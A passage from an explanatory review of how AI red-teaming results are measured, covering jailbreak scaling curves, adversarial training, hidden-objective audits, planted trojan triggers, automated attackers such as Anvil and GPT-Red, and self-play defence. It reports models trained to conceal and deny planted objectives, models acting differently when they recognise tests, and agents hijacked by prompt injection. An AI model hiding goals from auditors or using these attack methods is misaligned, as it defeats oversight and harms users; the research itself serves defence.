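Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They applied the Gumbel method to 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, an extrapolation of up to nearly three orders of magnitude. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

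A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 may still be useful when the question is whether a failure will happen once in a million messages or once in ten. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

In most of these tests, V(x) was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any replies, so the method would miss a harmful answer worded differently. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled replies and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst message would succeed more than half the time.

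The method also worked without an attacker. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked each assistant multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

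In all these experiments, the small test and the later messages came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' habits change or attackers adapt to the target. The developer of the shop's assistant could use the method to forecast the effect of more customers, but probably not the effect of people on a hostile forum discovering the shop.

### The gap between attacker and target

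A better attacker may need fewer attempts. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models with four methods, including PAIR and TAP. They first trained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples, so that an attacker's own refusals would not affect the results. They measured each model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and defined the capability gap as

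gap = log(A/(1 − A)) − log(T/(1 − T)),

where A and T are the attacker's and target's exam scores. For a fixed target, success followed an S-shaped curve as the gap changed. The median curve was

log(S/(1 − S)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where S is the share of 50 harmful requests that the best of the four methods achieved, with up to 25 attempts per request.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Success rate on the median curve |
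|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | +0.98 | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |

A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched results for commercial reasoning models left out of the fit. This is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to the original data. However, the commercial models were all targets that scored higher than every attacker, so they tested only one end of the curve.

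The exam score is a rough measure of how well a target defends itself. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their scores, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training. Newer models generally score higher and may also have had more safety training, so it is impossible to tell from the curve how much of their robustness comes from ability. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and mathematics. Persuasive skill might explain this, but a multiple-choice exam does not measure persuasion directly.

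Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red teamers would become less effective as models improve. They used an exam score of 89.8% to represent a human attacker, without testing any people, and assumed that current automated attacks would remain typical. However, people can reuse a trick they discovered on one request, which these attacks do not do. The researchers also found that stronger attack methods shifted the curve in the attacker's favour.

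### Model size and computing power

Size alone does not reliably make models robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes as classifiers, so that every attack had a clear outcome. When the task was to recognise positive film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) almost every time and the largest (11.6 billion) less than 20% of the time. But when the task was to recognise spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

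The computing power spent on an attack had a more regular effect, with success rising smoothly for every family and size of model. Larger models also take more computation to attack because each query takes more. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore plots risk against the computation the attacker uses, which helps distinguish a model that resists attack from one that merely takes more computation to query. The paper applies this measure to models of different sizes and stages of training.

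In *adversarial training*, a developer trains a model on attacks found against it. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked their classifiers with GCG and trained them on the resulting attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power. The researchers plotted the computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computing power used for defence, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that if the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker would have to double its own to keep the same success rate.

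The slope was below 1 for every model size. At a slope of 0.5, a developer who used 100 times as much compute for training would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. However, larger models started from a position on the graph that was better for the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack if this trend continued beyond the model sizes they tested. The comparison also assumes that the attacker uses the method the model trained against. When the researchers placed the hostile text at the start of the input instead of the end, training did not reliably protect any model.

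These results come mainly from classifiers. In a smaller test with chat versions of Qwen2.5, the larger models were consistently harder to attack. The researchers think safety training explains the difference, since the developer had already trained the chat models to refuse harmful requests.

### More time to reason

A developer can also spend more computing power each time the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did this. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. More reasoning generally reduced the attacker's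 success rate, in many cases almost to zero, even though the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

Extra reasoning worked less reliably for requests that might or might not break a safety policy. The attacker could often find wording for which a helpful answer did not clearly violate the policy, and more reasoning would not settle what the policy meant. For the shop, extra reasoning might help the assistant follow a rule against naming Northgate Bikes, but would help less with a rule against "unhelpful comparisons".

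In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, as long as the reasoning was hidden. When the attacker could read it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, presumably because each extra step was another place for forbidden material to appear.

The benefit of extra reasoning may also depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. If so, models that were already robust would gain the most, and a developer could not rely on reasoning time to make up for poor training.

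### Laws or fits

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ holds for any model if the attempts are independent and p stays fixed. The power laws and S-shaped curves also depend on the researcher's choice of goals, attacks, models and judges.

Even the power law for repeated attempts may be only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent grows with the number of attempts. In this model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. With the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 37% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and 0.4% after 10,000. A power law that matched the curve's height and slope at 100 attempts would leave 2.4% unbroken after 10,000. In a set of 400 requests, that would be about ten unbroken requests instead of two, so which formula appears to fit can depend on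 a few very hard requests.

A growing exponent would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that failed most often. Biroli used results from up to 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts, and the predictions held under two automated judges and on requests left out of the fit. But the experiments used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the attacks added noise to the models' internal representation of the text. The theory does not cover attackers such as PAIR that use each reply to revise the next attempt.

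Repeated attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that variety can come only from random changes to the prompt or from randomness in the target or its defences. Sending an identical prompt 10,000 times to a model that always gives the same reply amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. A low ratio shows that the stated number of attempts is misleading, but a ratio near 1 does not prove that the attempts are independent.

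Within these limits, the curves are useful for forecasting. Hughes and colleagues extrapolated theirs to ten times the budget with an average error of a few percentage points, so a developer could reasonably use a similar curve to estimate the same attack's success rate at ten times the budget. The 2026 tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 do not provide such a forecast, because they give success rates only at set budgets, not how those rates grow as the budget increases.

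Changing the attack can make the forecast obsolete. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using only random changes to the request. When they also put a many-example prompt in front of each request, they reached the same rate with 274 attempts.

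## Tests with a known answer and comparisons with human testers

A longer search usually finds more failures, but testers can't tell from its log how many it missed. Coverage is the share of real failures that a search finds. To calculate it, testers need to know the total number of failures, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. They can instead plant faults in a model and count how many the search finds, or run a second, separate search and check how much the two sets of findings overlap.

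Suppose one tester finds 40 faults in the bicycle shop's assistant and another finds 30, and 20 faults are on both lists. The first tester found two-thirds of the second tester's faults. If the second list is a fair sample of all the faults, the first tester found about two-thirds of the total, which is therefore about 60:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

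Together the testers found 50 faults, so about ten remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. In red teaming the estimate is usually too low, because a fault that is easy for one tester to find tends to be easy for the other. In the extreme case, two copies of the same attacking program would produce identical lists, and the formula would give an estimate of zero remaining faults.

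### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a fault in a language model and asked other researchers to find it. They trained the model to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score replies during training, even when a high score required behaviour that users would not want. They first trained it on invented documents describing quirks of these programs, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of the quirks. Afterwards the model also exploited quirks that had appeared only in the documents, which is evidence that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

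Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, like most outside testers, could only send messages and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

The result suggests that access to the model's weights and training data matters a great deal, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have been weaker or unlucky. The other three teams had both, so the game doesn't show whether the weights or the data were more useful. The data gave them an unusual advantage because it included invented documents describing the quirks that the model had learned to exploit. A developer searching the training data of a model with a naturally occurring fault might find no such description.

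### Competitions to recover planted triggers

A *trojan* is a planted fault that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, contestants received a model and a list of outputs that secret triggers would produce, and tried to recover the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the triggers, about the same as randomly chosen sentences of the right general kind.

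Contestants found it much easier to produce the listed outputs without the planted triggers. They could search for any text that produced a given output, much as GCG does, and the text they found usually had little to do with the trigger. A tester who counts a planted fault as found whenever the planted behaviour appears would therefore overestimate coverage. For example, the developer of the shop's assistant might plant a rule that makes it name Northgate when a message contains the words "blue saddle". A search might produce the name with a question about brake levers, which would be a real failure but would leave the planted one undiscovered.

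Contestants can also exploit how organisers plant the faults. *Competition Report: Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes another contest, in which the organisers planted a different trigger in each of five copies of a model. One approach was to compare the copies and look for the tokens whose embeddings differed most, since training on a trigger had changed the embeddings of its tokens. This worked well in the contest, but a developer looking for a natural fault has no set of near-identical models that differ only in that fault.

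### AuditBench and the realism of planted faults

A test with one hidden objective can show that an auditor succeeded once, but not how often it would succeed with other objectives. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test made up of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked directly. They then built an investigator agent, a language model that plans its own inquiry and uses tools, and compared how well it did with different tools.

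The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. This is some evidence that varied prompts help an auditor find faults.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on synthetic documents that described it and others on demonstrations of it, and the agent had more difficulty with the models trained on demonstrations. Training the models more effectively not to confess made them even harder to audit. An auditor's score on planted faults therefore partly reflects the planting method, and a high score on document-trained models would be a poor guide to how well the auditor would do on others.

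Natural faults probably differ from all of these. The model Tülu 3's habit of writing "I hope it is correct", for instance, was a side effect of examples meant to teach something else. Nobody had trained the model to hide the habit, which should make such a fault easier to find. But natural faults may also be harder to describe than planted ones, which usually come from one set of examples and can be described in a sentence. A natural fault may be a weak tendency that appears only when several unrelated conditions coincide. Also, people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

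Developers could check whether planted faults resemble natural ones by collecting faults that users discovered after a model's release, then running auditing agents on the original model without telling them what the users had found. If the agents that did best on planted faults also found the most natural ones, developers would have more reason to trust the planted tests. The natural faults would still be a biased sample, since they include only faults that somebody noticed.

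Developers also use deliberately misaligned models to test their own audits. Anthropic reports in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its past safety targets, that it tested its arguments about Claude's alignment this way, though less extensively than it had intended.

### Agents that look for unexpected behaviour

Researchers often give an auditing agent a suspicion to investigate rather than a specific forbidden reply to elicit. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. A researcher gives it a short instruction in plain language, such as to test whether the target will mislead a customer to protect its employer. A language model plays the customer and simulates any tools the target tries to use, such as a stock database. This model can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. When the conversation ends, a second model scores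 the transcript for a range of worrying behaviours, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring transcripts.

To test the shop's assistant, the agent might pretend to be a customer whose brakes have failed, then have the simulated database show that the shop sold a faulty batch. The assistant might not name a rival but might do something worse, such as deny that there was a recall.

Anthropic had earlier tested related agents on planted faults. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an investigator agent play the hidden-objective game. A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%. A separate agent explored many topics briefly, followed up whatever looked suspicious, and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

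Simply repeating an investigation makes at least one success more likely. With a 13% chance each time, ten independent investigations would include at least one correct answer

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

of the time. But an auditor of a real model has no answer key and has to decide which of the ten reports to believe. Agreement between reports helps only if the agents are not all inclined to make the same mistake. The figure of 42% is more useful than the best of many tries because the combined report had to settle on an answer.

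The agent's result of seven out of ten behaviours measures coverage directly, but the sample is small. If the ten were drawn at random from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's true rate on that set would be about 35% to 93%.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, trained its investigator agents differently. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find prompts that would produce a given behaviour, and rewarded it for finding several different kinds of prompt. The agents got harmful replies for every request in a selected set and made the target model assert falsehoods in 85% of tests for that behaviour. Because the researchers had chosen the behaviours, these success rates do not show how many unknown faults the agents would find in a new model.

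Researchers also use auditing agents to check attempts to fix a model's behavior. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, ran Petri on models that AI agents had retrained to reduce failures such as deception. The retrained models also behaved better in Petri's longer conversations, even though the agents had not used Petri to choose their methods. But this check is limited by how well Petri covers each kind of failure.

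### Targets that recognise a test

An audit is less informative if the target behaves differently because it has recognised the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Much more capable models have appeared since.

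The effect on a failure rate depends on how often the target recognises the test and what it then does. If q is the share of test conversations that it recognises, the tester measures

q · V(recognised) + (1 − q) · V(unrecognised),

where each V is the average violation rate in conversations of that kind. Suppose the shop's assistant misleads customers in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 1%, a tenth of what customers would experience. The tester sees only the 1% and cannot work backwards from it without knowing q. Running ten times as many tests would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

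A test can also overstate the danger, because a target that takes a conversation for a game may play along with a scenario that it would refuse in real use. Reading the target's written reasoning for remarks about being tested catches some of these cases, but a model can react to signs that a situation is artificial without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

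A simulated environment contains many possible clues that it isn't real, such as a database whose results are too convenient or a customer who never makes a typo. A tester could replay real conversations up to the point of interest, then compare the target's behaviour there with its behaviour in a fully invented version. If the behaviour differed, the invented version would be poor evidence about ordinary use.

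A target's awareness of being tested matters less in a search for jailbreaks, because a forbidden reply that an attacker can get by sending a certain message is harmful whatever the target inferred about the sender. Awareness matters most for claims about what a model would do unprompted and for tests that find no bad behavior, because a target that behaves well only during tests produces the same results as a safe one.

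### People and programs on the same challenges

Human testers provide the second list needed to estimate a program's coverage, but most comparisons count successes instead. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla et al., 2025) examined 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges on Crucible, a website where people practise breaking AI systems. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were about five times as fast when they succeeded.

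The users chose whether to automate, and only 5.2% did. People who can write an attack program may be better at breaking AI systems even when they type every message by hand. They may also have automated only the challenges that suited automation. The 22-point gap is therefore evidence that skilled users with programs do well, but it does not show how much a typical user would gain from automating. To measure that, an organiser could randomly assign users to work with or without automation.

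*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces. The contest did not include a matched program for comparison. Participants made 1.8 million attempts at prompt injection, and more than 60,000 of them, or about 3%, made an agent break a policy. When the researchers reused a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, nearly all of the models failed on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. The developer of an attacking program could use such a collection as the second list by keeping it out of the program's training and then counting how many kinds of attack the program rediscovered.

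People find it harder to break systems that put a separate classifier in front of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on one such system without finding an attack that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had succeeded against deployed classifiers that had long resisted human attacks. The many hours people had spent failing to break them were therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appeared. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, had a reported success rate of 84%, compared with 13% for people.

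### Anvil

The most detailed comparison so far involves Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude and described in November 2026. Anthropic developed it from its earlier investigator agent. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press account of Anthropic's technical post, Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each adapts its messages to the replies. Researchers can give it starting strategies.

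Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with human testers in three areas. In biology, both tried to get past classifiers that block dangerous answers. In cybersecurity, they tried to make a protected model carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment. In the third area, they tried to make a model reveal reasoning that its developer keeps hidden.

| Area | Measure | People | Anvil |
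|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Most severe jailbreak in 24 pairs of question and classifier | Ahead in none, level in 1 | Ahead in 23, level in 1 |
| Cybersecurity | Successes in 24 pairs of task and model | 11 reported, of 22 tried | 24 |
| Hidden reasoning | Requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

In the biology test, Anthropic used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers as in the bounties it ran between April and September 2026, which paid outsiders for jailbreaks. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties lasted weeks or months. In one bounty, 智东西 reports, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

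Comparing Anvil with human testers by hours worked can mislead, because Anvil's parallel sessions can fit a lot of work into one day. Comparing by number of requests is fairer, and Anvil's jailbreaks were still more severe on average, so its advantage in biology does not come only from sending more messages.

Anvil may also have had more access than the human testers. It has a tool for probing the classifier's scores, which Anthropic's previous automated system lacked, while a participant in a bounty would normally see only whether the classifier had blocked a message. Like GCG's loss, a score shows whether a failed attempt came close, so an attacker who can see it could need far fewer requests. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the previous system completed 75, but Anvil had other new tools too, so this comparison does not isolate the value of the scores.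 To do that, Anthropic could run Anvil without the probing tool or give human testers the same scores.

In the cybersecurity test, the two sides did not follow the same rule for success. Anthropic examined the 11 successes the outside experts reported and found that in nine of them, the experts had used a less protected or unprotected model to write or run some of the code. Anthropic counts a success only if the protected model performs every step, which leaves the experts with two. This rule makes sense for measuring what that model's safeguards prevent, but a real attacker could use a second model, and the experts might have met the rule more often if they had aimed to from the start. The size of Anvil's lead is therefore uncertain, although even with all 11 of the experts' successes counted, Anvil succeeded on more than twice as many pairs.

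For hidden reasoning, the ratio of 235 compares how many requests each side needed for its first success, which is partly a matter of luck. If every request had the same independent chance of success for both sides, Anvil would lead by a factor of 235 or more in only about one in 236 comparisons, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The human testers must have been running scripts, because they made 102,200 requests in the more than 27 hours it took them to find their first substantial leak, or about one a second. The test therefore compared automation directed by a language model with automation directed by experts. Each side's worst leaks were about equally severe.

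Anthropic also sampled the records of the human testers and Anvil in the biology test and had Claude sort their attacks into strategies. Of the 54 strategies, both used 30, only the human testers used 18, and only Anvil used 6. Anvil therefore found 63% of the human testers' 48 strategies, and they found 83% of Anvil's 36. Anvil scored higher on average with 21 of the 30 shared strategies.

Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers, who used a wider range of strategies. A developer who wants to know how bad the worst jailbreak might be would learn more from Anvil, but one who relied on it alone would have missed 18 strategies, a third of those known. These were generally less dangerous, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for the six that only Anvil used, but they could become more dangerous if a better attacker used them.

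With these counts, the formula for two lists gives (48 × 36)/30, or about 58 strategies in all, of which only about four would be unknown. The true number is probably higher. Anvil may have received some of its starting strategies from earlier human work, which would inflate the overlap, and Claude was trained on what people have written about attacking AI systems. The count also depends on how finely Claude divided the strategies, and the samples may have missed the rarest ones.

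Anthropic ran both sides of these comparisons and judged the results itself. Outsiders would have trouble repeating them with an ordinary Claude account. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's safeguards, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. The safeguards make the system harder for criminals to copy, but they also mean that outside testers need special access from Anthropic.

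### How instructions change the findings

Human choices affect an automated search even when no person writes the attacks, because somebody has to describe the task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some left the harm undefined, while others listed categories with criteria for each.

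The researchers then used a simulation to test the effect of instructions. They started with five real sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model adapted each set to three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For each version, the same attacking model wrote 100 prompts and refined them with PAIR against five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The same judge assessed every attack.

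For the shop, the three levels of detail might be "make the assistant break its rules", "make it recommend a competitor" and "make it recommend Northgate Bikes for brake levers". Feffer and colleagues found that the broadest and most specific versions had higher success rates than those in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium ones. Including examples in the instructions was associated with more successes, and defining the harm with fewer. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model served as both attacker and target.

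The evidence is strongest for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, because Feffer and colleagues changed these themselves and can attribute differences to those changes. They did not separately vary the length, examples or definitions, which came with the five original texts. The texts also differed in tone, layout and much else, and five are too few to separate these influences. The researchers could test the effect of examples by removing them from a text and leaving the rest unchanged.

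A higher success rate does not always mean better instructions, either. An attacker told only to look for physical harm can choose an easy case, while one given a specific goal has to achieve it. Defining the harm might lower the success rate by keeping the attacker to what the tester cares about. An attacker told to look for three kinds of harm has no reason to look for a fourth, however often it succeeds. Feffer and colleagues conclude that published results should include the instructions that produced them.

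### Assigned personas

Testers can also vary who the attacker pretends to be. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added invented characters to RainbowPlus, a search that, like Rainbow Teaming, rewrites stored prompts to cover different risks and styles. They gave the rewriting model a description of a person, including details such as age, occupation and background, and had it write as that person might. Some characters were experts in manipulation and others were ordinary users. In another version, a model invented new characters to suit each prompt.

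Each condition had 200 rounds of ten rewritten prompts. The variety score is higher when prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Successful prompts | Rounds with at least one success | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 44% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 60% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 78% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 45% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 40% | 0.54 |
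| Experts invented for each prompt | 23% | 47% | 0.62 |
| Ordinary users invented for each prompt | 15% | 46% | 0.67 |

Both fixed expert personas succeeded more often than the search without personas, but their prompts were more alike. Expert personas invented for each prompt doubled the success rate without reducing variety. But they raised the share of successful rounds only from 44% to 47%, so most of their extra successes came in rounds that would probably have produced one anyway. That is a small gain for a developer who wants to know which combinations of risk and style are weak. Ordinary-user personas invented for each prompt produced the most varied wording and a slightly higher success rate than the search without personas.

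GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so the personas may have exploited habits peculiar to that model. The yoga instructor persona also reflects only GPT-4o's idea of how a yoga instructor writes. Deng and colleagues were responding to earlier research which argued that people's backgrounds affect the risks they notice. A real yoga instructor, for example, might notice that the assistant gives bad advice about a customer's injured knee. To find out whether the persona would notice it too, researchers could have real people and personas with matching backgrounds test the same target, then compare the faults each group finds.

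## Whether training against discovered attacks gives lasting control

Adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacks found against it, ideally looks for the weights θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the largest L(θ, x′, y) among all x′ in A(x) ].

x is an ordinary message, y is the reply the developer wants, and A(x) is the set of altered messages an attacker could send instead under the threat model. The loss L grows as the model's reply moves away from y. For the bicycle shop, x might be a question about a discontinued brake lever, and y might be a helpful answer that doesn't name a competitor. A(x) would then be all versions of that question with up to 50 words added. The part in brackets is the attacker's search for the message that produces the highest loss, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that loss.

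No program can do the inner search exactly, because there are too many messages to try. The worst message also changes whenever training changes the weights, so the program would have to search again after every step. In practice it trains on the worst message it has found, whose loss may be far below the true maximum.

Suppose the most effective English question about parts elicits the rival's name 90% of the time and the most effective Welsh one 80%, but the search tries only English. Training could then cut the highest rate the search can find from 90% to 1%, while the true maximum falls only to 80%. A certified guarantee would set an upper limit on the true maximum, but known certificates cover only small changes to an input.

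The search for attacks also has to continue during training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) points out that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks failed quickly against new ones. Searching for fresh attacks inside the training loop gave classifiers meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

*Self-play* trains an attacker and a defender against each other, so the search for attacks happens during training. OpenAI moved toward this with an attacker for the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas, described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacker could test a planted instruction in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning before finalizing the instruction. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but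 the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this kind.

GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, trains against many defending models at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as success. GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack while finishing the user's task. A defender that refused everything wouldn't earn the reward. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find different attacks to keep earning rewards. After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

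OpenAI ran all the tests in this table itself.

| Test | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a 2025 prompt-injection arena | GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, people in 13% |
| Vending machine in OpenAI's office | A live AI agent | GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals |
| A class of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.6 Sol | Success fell from over 95% to below 10% |
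| Hardest benchmark of direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | One-sixth as many failures as the best model of four months earlier |
| GPT-Red's own direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% succeeded |

GPT-Red's results in the arena and against the vending machine show that it is a strong attacker. The arena's scenarios and goals differed from those in its training. For the vending machine, it practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to sell expensive goods for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI also reports testing GPT-Red against a coding agent in ten unfamiliar scenarios, where it stole data in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when instructed to attack. This is some evidence that self-play improved the attacker's general ability. The size of GPT-Red's lead over people in the arena depends partly on each side's effort, which the two percentages don't measure.

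None of this establishes that training on GPT-Red's attacks gives lasting protection. The 0.05% figure comes closest, but it measures robustness to GPT-Red, whose injections GPT-5.6 had trained on. OpenAI says that it calculates GPT-Red's success rates on scenarios held out of training, but GPT-Red had finished its own training before it could learn GPT-5.6's particular weaknesses. In Go, further training let a defeated attacker beat the repaired KataGo. OpenAI could run the equivalent test by resuming GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6 and measuring how much computing power it needs before its attacks start succeeding again.

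Other attacks already succeed more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of a "stronger" set of prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Successes would probably accumulate more slowly in practice, but a 3.8% success rate would do little to deter an attacker who can easily retry.

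*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the system has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Good results on prompt injection are therefore weak evidence about those attacks. The paper attributes the improvement in robustness to simultaneous increases in the attacker's search on each attempt, the computing power for self-play and the range of training scenarios.

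### Training the judge as well

An attacker and a defender can both learn to exploit a weak judge. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the judge too, updating the three models in turn. All three started from the same open model, Qwen3, in one of three sizes.

The judge scores each of the defender's replies −1 if it is unsafe, 0 if it is a plain refusal and +1 if it is safe and helpful. The shop's assistant would score −1 for naming Northgate, 0 for saying "I can't help with that" and +1 for offering to order the lever from its manufacturer.

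After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one public benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another. The defender's scores on four tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions changed by less than a point. The two attack benchmarks are separate from the training loop, so they are better evidence than the trained attacker's own success rate. But they are fixed collections of prompts, so they don't show how well the defender would resist an attacker trained to beat it.

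The most useful experiment removed parts of the attacker's training. The variety score is higher when its prompts differ more.

| Attacker's training | Variety | Success on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing defender and penalty for repetition | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Changing defender only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty for repetition only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
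| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

When an attacker faced an unchanging defender and was not penalised for repetition, it settled on a few templates. These nearly always beat the weak model but almost never beat the better one. A changing defender seems to increase the variety of attacks more than an explicit penalty does, which is a point in favour of self-play.

The main doubt is about the judge's accuracy. On a set of labelled replies, the 14-billion-parameter judge finished at 98.2% accuracy, but the two smaller judges reached only 64.3% and 56.2%. The defender is not penalized for an unsafe reply that the judge misses. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed loop could amplify such errors from round to round.

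### Repairs designed by AI agents

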